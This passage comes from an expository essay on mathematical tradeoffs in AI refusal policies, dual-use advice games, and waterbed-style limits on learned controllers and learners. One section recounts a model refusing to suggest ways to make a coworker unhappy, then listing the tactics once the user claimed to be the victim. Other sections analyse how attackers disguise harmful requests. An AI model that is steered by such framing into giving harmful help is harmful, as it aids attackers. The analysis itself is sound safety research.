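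A small example shows how decisions can reveal this much. Suppose a doctor has to choose, without any tests, whether to treat each patient for an ulcer. Treating a patient who has one is worth 1, treating a healthy patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The doctor should treat if more than half of the patients have ulcers. Suppose that 60% do, but we don't know this. We tell the doctor that another ward has cured a randomly chosen fraction $q$ of the patients, and ask for a decision at each value of $q$. The doctor stops treating when $q$ passes one sixth, because $0.6 \times (1 - \tfrac16) = 0.5$. We can calculate the 60% from that switching point. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the switch may come too early or too late, and our estimate can be anywhere from 55% to 67%. With a regret of at most 0.01, it lies between 59.4% and 60.6%.

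Other interventions reveal what causes what. Suppose that half the patients carry a certain bacterium, and that 90% of carriers and 30% of non-carriers have ulcers. The bacterium might cause ulcers, or ulcers might let the bacterium grow. We tell the doctor that an antibiotic has removed the bacterium from everyone. If the bacterium causes ulcers, only 30% of patients now have them, and the doctor should stop treating. If ulcers let the bacterium grow, 60% of patients still have them, and the doctor should continue. A doctor with low regret in both cases must know the direction of causation. In the actual proof, a similar search finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes, and these are used to find every probability and arrow in the network.

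This theorem is a requirement on agents, not a tradeoff, because nothing in it gets worse when something else improves. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that low-regret policies for all these changes can be worked out from an accurate causal model. An agent that learns the model can therefore do well under all of them at once.

The requirement does produce a floor on regret for agents that cannot learn the model. Medical records that contain only the percentages above fit both directions of causation equally well. Suppose a learner trained on them treats a fraction $t$ of the patients after the antibiotic. Its regret is $0.4t$ if the bacterium causes ulcers and $0.2(1-t)$ if ulcers cause the bacterium. The larger of the two is smallest at $t = \tfrac13$, where both are about 0.13, so no learning algorithm can guarantee less. One controlled trial of the antibiotic would remove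 this floor.

The theorem's proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment before the environment determines the utility. That includes classifying images but excludes most work with tools, where each action changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to all the relevant variables, and an agent that copes with fewer may know only part of the causal structure. Rare exceptions remain, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average, and so doesn't affect the best decisions. Some changes, such as adding new variables to the environment, don't fit naturally into the class the theorem considers.

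The theorem allows the agent to be told which change has occurred. Being told only makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this harder case for tasks with many steps. The planner keeps probabilities for the current state and for which change has occurred, and updates both as it observes. For a limited number of steps, the best achievable value has the same mathematical form as in ordinary planning under uncertainty, so similar planning methods can work. This is a way to build agents for a stated set of changes, but it doesn't establish a limit on what those agents can achieve.

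### The testing bound for refusals

For users with hidden intentions, there is a limit on every refusal policy, and its proof takes one line. Let $x$ be everything the policy can observe about a request, including the text, the earlier conversation and the user's account. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability of seeing $x$ when the request is harmful, and $P_B(x)$ the probability when it is benign. The policy refuses with probability $r(x)$ and otherwise answers. The rate of answering harmful requests plus the rate of refusing benign ones is

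$$\sum_x \Big[ P_H(x)\,(1 - r(x)) + P_B(x)\,r(x) \Big] \;\ge\; \sum_x \min\big(P_H(x), P_B(x)\big) = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

The inequality holds because the bracket is a weighted average of $P_H(x)$ and $P_B(x)$, and an average can't be smaller than the smaller of the two. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of observations under the two kinds of request. It is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never overlap. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, proves the bound as a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. The notes also show that a policy reaches the bound exactly if it refuses whenever a harmful request is at least as likely as a benign one to produce $x$.

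Suppose that 10% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones consist of the same ambiguous question, and all the others are easy to classify. The distance is then 0.9, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.1. A policy that always refuses the ambiguous question turns away 10% of benign requests. One that always answers it helps with 10% of harmful requests, and one that flips a coin refuses 5% of benign requests and helps with 5% of harmful ones. Even a model with unlimited intelligence couldn't get the sum below 0.1, because the data doesn't contain the user's intention.

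Better evidence about users can lower the sum. Suppose nine out of ten benign users who ask the ambiguous question can show a professional credential, and no harmful user can. The overlap shrinks to the benign users without credentials, whose requests make up 1% of all benign requests. The distance rises to 0.99, and the sum can fall to 0.01. The policy that achieves this refuses the question unless the user shows a credential.

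The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two error rates, but the sum can generally be higher. If 30% of benign requests and only 10% of harmful ones used the ambiguous question, refusing it would add 0.3 to the sum and answering it would add 0.1, so a policy that refuses it could lower the sum by answering instead. Every reduction in one rate causes an equal increase in the other only when a request is equally likely in both groups.

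The two rates also don't show how many requests are in each group. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then among a million requests, refusing the ambiguous question turns away 99,900 benign ones to stop 100 harmful ones. A developer may still want to refuse it if the harm is severe enough. Weighting the two errors changes the floor and the best policy, but the proof works the same way.

### Attackers who choose their disguise

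So far, harmful requests have had fixed probabilities, but real attackers can find out what gets refused and change their wording. Suppose benign users ask question 1 half the time and question 2 half the time, and an attacker can use either as a disguise. If the attacker always asks question 1, a policy that refuses only that question stops every attack and refuses half of benign requests, so the two error rates sum to 0.5. But the attacker can then switch to question 2. A policy that has to work against both disguises can't get the sum below 1, which is no better than refusing everything.

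This is a case of a general result in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026), which studies tests in which each side is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The smallest possible sum of the two worst-case error rates is still 1 minus a distance, but the distance is now between the closest mixtures of the two sets. In the example, each disguise is at a distance of 0.5 from benign behaviour, but an even mixture of the two disguises is identical to benign behaviour, so the distance between the closest mixtures is 0. The older version of this theorem, by Charles Kraft and Lucien Le Cam, already covers text, because there are only countably many possible texts. Larsson and colleagues extend it to all sets of distributions, using a subtler notion of mixture.

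An attacker who can imitate benign requests perfectly therefore raises the floor to 1. But the attacker also has to ask for something useful. If benign users rarely make the requests that lead to dangerous information, imitating typical benign users doesn't help the attacker. The set of disguises should therefore contain only requests whose answers would be useful to the attacker.

### Answers between yes and no

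The testing bound assumes that the policy either answers or refuses, and that every answer to a harmful request does harm. The audit in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) instead sorts responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, and counts only unsafe answers to toxic prompts as harmful compliance. Under this scheme, a model that gives a safe answer to every prompt never complies harmfully and never refuses a harmless request.

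OpenAI has trained models to look for such answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to answer or refuse, handled two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The newer training method scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A seriously unsafe response gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. GPT-5, which was trained this way, withheld the figures when given the neutral wording, but offered general guidance and pointed to professional standards.

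Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The newer method made responses to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. They also report that it made models substantially more helpful.

A partial answer can get below the testing bound because it is a third action, besides refusing and answering in full. Suppose 10% of benign users and 10% of attackers ask the ambiguous question, and a general answer gives benign users 70% of what they need and attackers 20% of what they want. The combined loss is $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.05$, half the loss from refusing or answering in full. The loss would fall to zero only if some answer gave benign users everything they need and attackers nothing. Whether such an answer exists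 depends on the subject, and more skill at writing answers may help find it.

### When advice for the defender also reaches the attacker

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether a sufficiently capable adviser can always find an answer that helps only well-meaning users. In their opening experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch out for. Perhaps a cleverer answer would have helped a real victim without giving ideas to a bully.

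To settle the question in at least one setting, they model the conflict as a zero-sum game. A defender chooses a row of a table and an attacker simultaneously chooses a column. The entry where they meet is the defender's gain and the attacker's loss. Both players know the whole table, and both can choose at random, with whatever probabilities they like. The defender's optimal strategy maximizes the average payoff the defender is guaranteed, and the attacker's optimal strategy minimizes the highest average payoff the defender can get. In a large game, either strategy may be too hard for the players to calculate. An AI with unlimited computing power can calculate both, and gives advice.

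Their Theorem 2 states that three conditions can't all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the advice lets the defender calculate an optimal strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice isn't enough for the attacker to calculate an optimal strategy.
- **No situational awareness.** The AI gives the same advice to both players, and both have everything they need to interpret it.

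The theorem covers almost all zero-sum games, except those in which a player has too many equally good replies. It assumes the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations and similar problems.

The proof works because the attacker's optimal strategy can be worked out from the defender's. Suppose a defender can guard one of two sites. The defender loses 3 if site 1 is attacked unguarded, 1 if site 2 is attacked unguarded, and nothing if the attacked site is guarded. The best strategy is to guard site 1 with probability ¾, because the average loss is then ¾ whichever site is attacked. An attacker who knows this strategy first checks which sites are worth attacking and finds that both are equally good. The attacker's optimal strategy must also make the defender's two options equally good. If $q$ is the probability of attacking site 1, the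 defender loses $1 - q$ on average by guarding site 1 and $3q$ by guarding site 2. Setting these equal gives $q = \tfrac14$.

With two sites, the attacker could have worked this out alone. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which few of them to use. From the advice, the attacker learns which options the defender will use, and can then find with a simple check which of its own options do best against them. In the games the theorem covers, the two sets have the same size, so the attacker is left with a system of linear equations that has exactly one solution.

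#### The complexity assumption

The tradeoff is interesting only if the attacker couldn't solve the game without help. Mattsson and colleagues compare two classes of problems, P and DET. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the input size. DET contains the problems that reduce to calculating a determinant, such as solving linear equations, which many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. Solving a zero-sum game from scratch is among the hardest problems in P. If DET is smaller than P, which is a conjecture, an attacker limited to DET can solve every game with the advice but not without it. If the two classes were equal, the theorem would still be true, but the attacker would need no advice.

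This version limits the attacker unusually tightly, since in practice people treat problems in P as easy. The paper's second example uses harder problems. A defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker strikes one target with half the defender's total strength. The attacker should strike the first target two thirds of the time if the resources can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, and half the time otherwise. Finding out whether such a split exists is NP-complete, so no fast method works for every case unless P = NP. The defender's optimal strategy reveals the answer, because it uses an equal split whenever one exists.

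#### What the theorem implies for the defender

The defender's optimal strategy still works without secrecy. The guard who protects site 1 three quarters of the time loses ¾ on average even if the attacker has read the same advice, and no attacker can increase that loss. The theorem concerns what the players can calculate, and the defender may still be better off with public advice than with none. Mattsson and colleagues say that it is less clear how to measure the tradeoff in this model.

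Withholding advice in a few games doesn't avoid the result either, because the proof applies to each game separately. In any game where the defender receives an optimal strategy, the attacker receives one too.

### Sharing facts instead of strategies

The tradeoff is easier to measure when the players lack facts rather than computing power. In a second model, the AI knows something about the world that the players don't, and both players trust what it tells them.

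In one game, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one place. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets ½. Without advice, each player gets ½ on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it but has to share it half the time, for an average of ¾. If the AI tells both players, they always share it and each gets ½. The game is symmetric, so no public message can help the defender.

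A different game allows public advice that helps only the defender. It has four equally likely states, and the players' payoffs always add up to 1. Only the defender's choice matters in states A and B, and only the attacker's matters in C and D. The player whose choice matters wins 1 by choosing correctly. Without advice, both players guess and the defender expects ½. If the AI always announces the state, the defender wins in A and B and loses in C and D, so the defender still expects ½.

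The AI can do better by announcing the state when it is A or B and sending the same message in both C and D. The defender then wins every time in A and B, and the attacker still has to guess in C and D. This raises the defender's average to ¾. Private advice would give the same average here because some facts are useful to only one side. However, Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public messages is NP-hard even in a restricted class of security games.

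Outside zero-sum games, an informed adviser can hurt the defender it is trying to help. In one example, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. Without an adviser, the attacker launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. An AI adviser that can prove the defender's strength will do so when the defender is strong, which deters the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance never to speak, but without that commitment it always has a reason to speak when the defender is strong.

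### Changing what the adviser knows

The testing bound and Theorem 2 hold however intelligent the adviser is, but both depend on what the adviser knows staying fixed. "No situational awareness" corresponds to a total variation distance of 0, because the attacker can make any request that the defender can. The testing bound then gives a sum of at least 1 for every policy that only answers or refuses. Theorem 2 covers any advice, but only in its class of games, and the four-state game shows that some public advice avoids the problem. If the adviser learns something that distinguishes the two kinds of user, the testing bound decreases and Theorem 2's third condition no longer holds.

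Mattsson and colleagues suggest several ways to change what an AI adviser can observe or who receives its messages. A company can vet users before giving them access, as some developers already do by releasing their most capable models first to approved organisations. The AI can ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than a bully, or measure how long the user takes to reply. It could also encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. A new sensor changes a robot's plant in much the same way.

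The AI could also give up some helpfulness by offering only approximate strategies, or by adding randomness so that nobody can rely on its advice completely. Mattsson and colleagues expect commercial pressure against this, since users want the most useful answers. Whether models that refuse more also help less in practice is a separate empirical question.

They are also cautious about their model. They chose zero-sum games because helping and harming have precise meanings there, but they don't think most real conflicts are zero-sum. The players in the model meet once, whereas a real user may talk to an AI for months. No real adviser has unlimited computing power or perfect knowledge, and limits on computation may be the wrong way to measure what attackers can do. The roles may also change, because a defender who learns enough about an attacker could use the advice to attack first.

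Longer contact doesn't necessarily let the AI tell users apart, because an attacker can invent a history of being bullied, or behave well for weeks to obtain one valuable answer. In the testing bound, these tactics count as additional disguises, which can bring the closest mixtures of harmful and benign behaviour together again. According to Mattsson and colleagues, the value of past interactions depends on what the AI can verify and on how hard it is to imitate a defender. A credential that takes ten years to earn keeps out far more impostors than a sympathetic story does.

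## Looking for a substitute for frequency and a quantity that is conserved

A floor or a threshold requires only a plant and a disturbance class. A waterbed effect also requires a quantity to add up and a set of places to add it over. In Bode's law, the quantity is the logarithm of sensitivity and the places are frequencies. An agent that writes code or answers questions has no obvious counterpart of either, so anyone who claims that improving it in one place must make it worse in another has to find substitutes. Candidates for the places include real frequency, the fineness of detail in an image, the functions a learner may have to learn, tasks, and possible outputs.

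### What frequency does in Bode's law

The list of frequencies is fixed before any controller is designed, and it is the same for every controller. An index that depends on the agent can make a tradeoff appear where there is none. Suppose two agents each fail a random 10% of the same 1,000 questions, and we group the questions by whether the first agent passed them. The second agent fails only about 10 of the 100 questions that the first failed, and about 90 of the 900 that the first passed. It seems to have fixed 90 failures and caused 90 others, but the two agents are equally good and the gains did not cause the losses.

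The weight on each frequency also doesn't depend on the controller. Bode's integral gives every radian per second the same weight, while other laws use unequal weights determined by the plant. For a plant with an unstable pole $p$, *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) gives a waterbed theorem for $T$, the factor by which the loop passes sensor errors to the output. If the pole is real, the weight at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $p/(p^2+\omega^2)$. When $p$ is 1 radian per second, half of the total weight lies below 1 radian per second, so a controller that keeps $|T|$ at or below ½ throughout that range must let it reach at least 2 at some higher frequency.

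If the weights could vary with the agent, almost anything could be made to add up to a constant. Suppose agent A has error rates of 10% and 20% on two tests, and agent B has 5% and 10%. B is better on both, but if we count only the first test for A and only the second for B, both total 10%.

Finally, the weighted total has to be the same for every admissible controller. In Bode's law, this holds only when the quantity being totaled is the logarithm of $|S|$. A loop that halves errors in one band and doubles them in another of the same width has an average $|S|$ of 1.25 over the two bands, while a loop that divides and multiplies them by ten has an average of 5.05. The average of $\ln|S|$ is zero for both. A substitute could use another quantity, but it would need its own proof that the total is fixed.

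### Real frequency in trained policies

A neural network that controls a motor acts on physical signals, so ordinary frequency applies. The network is nonlinear, but for small deviations around a steady state we can replace it with its slopes, meaning how much each output changes per unit change in each input. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) calculates these slopes by automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients when training neural networks. The plant and the slopes together form a linear loop, which has a sensitivity function and obeys Bode's law like any other. If the policy has memory, the linear model must include it.

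For example, suppose a small network controls the earlier motor, whose loop gain is $k/(s(s+1))$, and turns the angle error $e$ into the command $4\tanh(e)$. With no load, the motor settles at $e = 0$, where the slope is 4, so the loop behaves as it did earlier with $k = 4$. If a constant load requires a command of 3, the motor settles where $\tanh(e) = 0.75$ and the slope is 1.75. A disturbance at 0.1 radians per second then shrinks to about a seventeenth of its size instead of a fortieth, and the peak amplification falls from 2.28 to 1.71. Bode's total is zero at both steady states, even though the same network has a different sensitivity function at each.

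Training for reward alone doesn't ensure a low peak. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman, 2018) showed that reinforcement learning can produce controllers that become unstable when the plant changes slightly, even on a classical linear problem. A change to the training improved the stability margins. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) trains a network to maximise reward while keeping a chosen disk margin, which measures how much the plant's gain and timing can change together before the loop becomes unstable.

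#### Sensitivity peaks with and without a model

Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much speed two learning methods must give up to keep the sensitivity peaks low. The plant is a motor with a main time constant of 1 and a second, shorter time constant $\tau$ that both methods ignore. Each controller samples the motor's angle and speed every 0.1 time units and multiplies them by learned gains.

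The model-free method learns its gains directly from recorded states, actions and costs. The model-based method first fits a simple model of the motor and then calculates the best gains for that model. Both minimise the squared angle error plus a penalty on the size of the control signal. Svedlund and colleagues started with a high penalty, which gives a slow and cautious controller, and lowered it until the peak of $|S|$ reached 1.7 or the peak of $|T|$ reached 1.3. This gave the shortest rise time within those limits. Rise time is how long the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final value after a step in the target.

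| Neglected time constant $\tau$ | Rise time, model-free | Rise time, model-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 5.14 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 23.0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 71.9 | 2.15 |

The two methods are equally fast when there are no neglected dynamics, but with a neglected time constant of 0.1, the model-free controller is about 49 times slower under the same limits on the peaks.

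Bode's law doesn't explain this gap. Both loops take at least one step to respond and have no unstable poles, so the discrete-time law that Emami-Naeini and de Roover derived gives both a total of zero. The law would also allow a much faster loop. If a time constant of 0.1 made the motor unusable above 10 radians per time unit, then by the earlier formula for the smallest possible peak, a controller with a peak of 1.7 could still cut disturbances to a tenth of their size up to about 1.9 radians per time unit. But by a common rule of thumb, a loop with a rise time of 54 responds only to signals slower than about 0.04 radians per time unit.

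The gap therefore reflects the learning method. A controller that also observed the neglected part of the motor might be faster than the model-based one, so the model-based times aren't lower limits either. Svedlund and colleagues report that filtering out fast signals makes the model-free method much less sensitive to the neglected dynamics, though still less robust than the model-based method. This experiment used learned linear gains, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for deep networks.

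#### A neural network at a gravitational-wave observatory

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. Controllers keep the mirrors aligned against ground motion, most of which is below 3 hertz (cycles per second). Between 10 and 30 hertz, the alignment sensors pick up mostly their own noise, so a controller that reacts at those frequencies shakes the mirrors and hides the signal.

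Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a neural network for one of the hardest of these control loops, using a simulation built from measurements of the detector. Their reward uses three frequency filters. One measures slow alignment errors, another measures control action between 8 and 30 hertz, and the third measures anything above 40 hertz. Each filter's output becomes a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the scores, so a policy has to do well in all three bands. During training they varied the strength of the ground motion and the frequency of the mirrors' unstable motion.

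On the real detector in Livingston, Louisiana, the network injected less than a thirtieth of the existing linear controller's noise between 10 and 30 hertz, and as little as a hundredth in parts of that band. Below 3 hertz, the two controlled the mirrors about equally well. Engineers had been improving the linear controller for more than ten years.

Filtering out more noise does not get around the waterbed effect, because it barely changes Bode's integral. The noise passes through $T$, and since $S + T = 1$, cutting $T$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes $\ln|S|$ by only about 0.01. Filtering is limited instead by the delay that each extra stage adds, which brings the loop closer to instability.

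Buchli and colleagues also designed linear controllers by numerical optimisation, and these performed about as well as the network in simulation. The team judged them unsuitable for the detector because the controllers reacted very aggressively and were unstable by themselves. The old controller was therefore not at the limit for linear control. The results are good evidence that the new training method finds better controllers, but not that nonlinear controllers can exceed a limit on linear ones.

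#### Controllers that read text

A language model that reads temperatures as text and replies with heater settings has no slopes to calculate, because text changes in jumps. Engineers could still add a small oscillation to the temperature and measure the resulting error. But if the model doesn't respond to changes below half a degree, the ratio of the error to the oscillation depends on the oscillation's size, so no single sensitivity function describes the loop. For an agent that fixes software bugs, it isn't clear which quantity would oscillate.

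### Spatial frequency in images

Policies that play video games from the screen offer another kind of frequency, spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients (low spatial frequency) to fine texture (high spatial frequency). An attacker can often change a policy's action by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training exposes the policy to such changes while it learns.

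In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest image changes that altered a policy's action in three Atari games, with no pixel changing by more than 1/255 of its range. These changes contained a lot of fine texture for ordinary policies but were concentrated at lower frequencies for adversarially trained ones. Korkmaz concluded that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

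A policy's weakest point can move to a different frequency without the policy becoming less robust at any frequency. Suppose the ordinary policy can be fooled by a high-frequency change of size 1 or a low-frequency change of size 3, while fooling the trained policy takes sizes of 10 and 5. The smallest successful change has moved from high to low frequency, but the trained policy is more robust at both. To find a tradeoff, we need to test both policies with the same low-frequency changes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) makes the stronger claim that policies hardened only against high-frequency changes become more vulnerable to changes in a different frequency band.

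Even if this happens in every game, it isn't a conservation law. Spatial frequency is a good index, because the image's size determines the list of frequencies and each can count equally. But neither paper identifies a quantity with a fixed total. Bode's proof doesn't supply one, because it relies on the controller not knowing the future, whereas a policy sees the whole image at once and no part of the image corresponds to the future. A better training method may therefore reduce sensitivity at every spatial frequency.

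### Functions to be learned

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves a conservation law for kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at the training points. A function chosen in advance, called the kernel, measures how similar two points are and determines how much each training value counts. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel regression.

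The law concerns how well the algorithm would learn each of many possible target functions. Scale every target function $f$ so that its average square is 1, and let $\hat f$ be the function that the algorithm predicts after training. The learnability of $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } f(x)\,\hat f(x)$$

The learnability of $f$ is 1 if the algorithm learns $f$ perfectly and 0 if it always predicts zero. A complete orthogonal basis is a set of functions that don't overlap and from which we can build every other function by addition. If the algorithm fits its training data exactly, the learnabilities of the functions in such a basis add up to the number of training examples, $n$, whatever the kernel. If a ridge penalty stops it from fitting the data exactly, the total is less than $n$.

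The proof is short when there are finitely many inputs. The predictions are linear in the true values, so a matrix maps true values to predictions. The learnabilities over any such basis add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry measures how much the prediction at a point depends on the true value there. The entry is 1 at a training point, because the algorithm reproduces the value it was given, and 0 at any other point, because the algorithm was not given the value there. The sum is therefore $n$, the number of training points.

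Simon and colleagues tested this on a circle of ten points with a basis of ten wave patterns. Total learnability matched $n$ exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks. With four training points, a kernel might learn four patterns perfectly and the others not at all, or learn all ten with an average learnability of 0.4. Making the kernel favour one pattern cannot increase the learnability of the others.

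The law also explains why some functions are very hard for these algorithms to learn. One example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. When $d$ is odd and the kernel treats all directions alike, at least $2^{d-1}$ functions in the basis are as learnable as the parity of all $d$ bits. Since the learnabilities add up to $n$, the learnability of parity is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. With 21 bits and 100,000 examples, its learnability is at most 0.095 and its squared error is at least 0.82, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

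#### Learners outside the law

Like Bode's law, this law depends on both missing information and linearity. A controller can't use future disturbances, and a learner can't use values it hasn't seen. The missing information constrains every learner, but the fixed total requires linearity. Suppose we design a learner for targets that are always one of the ten patterns on the circle. The values at any four neighbouring points identify the pattern, so the learner can predict all ten points correctly for every pattern, and its learnabilities add up to 10 instead of 4. This learner isn't linear, because its prediction for the sum of two patterns isn't the sum of its predictions for each. It may also do badly on such sums, and the law's total doesn't include its performance on them.

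Neural networks that aren't extremely wide can also depart from the law, because training changes the features they use to compare inputs. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) tests networks on sparse parity, where the label depends on only a few unknown bits. On this problem, the number of examples that fixed kernels need grows faster than any polynomial, and networks that learn features can need fewer.

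Such results usually assume a particular distribution of inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, removes that assumption. In Barzilai's problem, the input consists of $m$ blocks of $m^2$ bits. Each block has an unknown rule that requires certain bits to have certain values, and the answer is yes if the input satisfies at least one rule. Any linear predictor over fixed features needs a number of features that grows exponentially with $m$. A two-layer network trained by gradient steps learns the problem under every input distribution, at a cost of at most

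$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error rate. This eventually grows more slowly than the number of fixed features, but because of the logarithm the advantage is guaranteed only for very large $m$. The result matters as a matter of principle, since it rules out extending every limit on fixed features to neural networks in general.

Simon and colleagues' law also applies to the training loop. It determines how a fixed amount of data can be divided among possible targets, so more data raises the total. It doesn't imply that a trained agent must get worse at one job when developers improve it at another.

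### Tasks and limited capacity

Tasks are perhaps the most natural substitute for frequency, since people often say that an agent can't be good at everything. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues work out when this is true for an agent with limited capacity. They doubt that the best-known theorem on the subject, the no-free-lunch theorem, explains the limits of real intelligence. The theorem weights all possible tasks equally, but real environments don't present them equally often.

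Their budget is a number of bits, $R$. The agent doesn't act on the state $S$ of the world directly but on an internal representation $\tilde S$, which can carry at most $R$ bits of information about $S$. If the budget is too small, the agent has to represent some different states in the same way and therefore treat them alike. To measure the damage, they compare the agent's policy with the best policy $\pi^*$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

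$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_i r_i \log\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

This is the general form of the measure $d$ in the limit for robot sensors. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is large if $p$ gives little probability to something that happens often under $r$. The smallest average divergence within the budget is the distortion-rate function:

$$D(R) = \min_{I(S;\tilde S)\,\le\, R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_S\,\|\,\pi_{\tilde S})\big]$$

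Here $\pi^*_S$ is the best policy's choice of action in state $S$, and $\pi_{\tilde S}$ is the agent's choice given its representation. Turner and colleagues define a task's complexity as $R^*$, the smallest budget at which $D$ reaches zero.

#### When capacity creates a tradeoff

A tradeoff requires goals that call for conflicting actions and a budget below $R^*$. If two rewards lie to the right, an agent that always moves right collects both and needs no capacity. If one lies to the left and the other to the right, the agent has to distinguish two situations, which takes 1 bit.

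The earlier falling-ball task is a one-step version of this, with the limit now on the agent's representation instead of its sensor. With a budget of zero bits, the agent must act the same way in both situations. If it goes left with probability $q$, its success rates are $q$ and $1-q$, which always add up to 1. With 0.28 bits, as with the sensor, it can succeed 80% of the time in both situations, for a sum of 1.6, or every time in one and about 46% of the time in the other, for a sum of 1.46. With 1 bit, it succeeds every time in both.

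So the sum is fixed only when the budget is zero. With any positive budget below 1 bit, there is still a frontier between the two success rates, but their sum changes along it. The frontier moves outward as the budget grows, and the tradeoff disappears once the budget reaches $R^*$. Capacity is a property of the agent, so this limit applies to every agent with the same capacity, but not to every possible agent. It could matter for a small model on a phone. Adding tasks to the list can raise $R^*$ and bring the tradeoff back.

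Turner and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much reward the agent loses:

$$V^* - V \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^*$ and $V$ are the total rewards of the best policy and of the limited agent, and a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. The bound guarantees that a small distortion causes a limited loss, but it doesn't prove that a large distortion causes a large loss. It is also quite loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and each reward is at most 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, and the bound reaches 10 when $D$ is only 0.02.

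#### Hedging and specialising

Turner and colleagues calculated the best policies for an agent in the middle of a three-by-three grid. On each trial the goal appeared in one of two known cells, and the state included the goal's location. They varied the positions of the two cells and set the odds of the goal appearing in each to either 50/50 or 70/30.

With goals on opposite edges, 1 bit was nearly enough for perfect play, but performance fell sharply with less. Goals in two neighbouring corners required more bits, yet an agent with very little capacity did better there because some moves brought it closer to both goals. Goals in opposite corners were the most demanding, and a limited agent moved almost at random.

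When the two goals were equally easy to exploit, limited agents hedged by going to each about half the time. When one goal was closer, they specialised in it, and more strongly if it also appeared more often. Selection under limited capacity can therefore favour agents that hedge or agents that specialise, depending on the payoffs.

The preference for hedging comes partly from the distortion measure. In the one-step version with equal odds, an agent that always goes left gets the same average reward as one that flips a coin. But under the logarithmic measure, a policy that never takes the right action in some situation has infinite distortion, so the coin flip has lower distortion. In the grid, hedging can also increase reward, because an agent that moves at random can still reach the goal after a wrong first step. Before using this result to predict what selection favours, we would have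 to check that selection also penalises complete failure at one task more than moderate failure at both.

### Outputs that share a fixed amount of probability

The zero-budget agent's success rates add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of going left and going right. The probabilities of all a language model's possible outputs for a given prompt also add up to 1, so if one output becomes more likely, others must become less likely. This fixed sum seems to be the kind of conserved total that a waterbed effect requires, and it also has a logarithmic form.

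Let $r_i$ be the probability that a reference model gives to output $i$, such as the model before some additional training, and let $p_i$ be the probability under any other model. For simplicity, suppose all these probabilities are positive. The change in output $i$, measured on a logarithmic scale, is $\log(p_i/r_i)$. Averaged with the reference model's probabilities as weights, the changes come to

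$$\sum_i r_i \log\frac{p_i}{r_i} = -\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) \;\le\; 0$$

The equality is the definition of the divergence with the fraction turned over. The inequality holds because $\ln x$ is never more than $x - 1$, so with natural logarithms the left-hand side is at most

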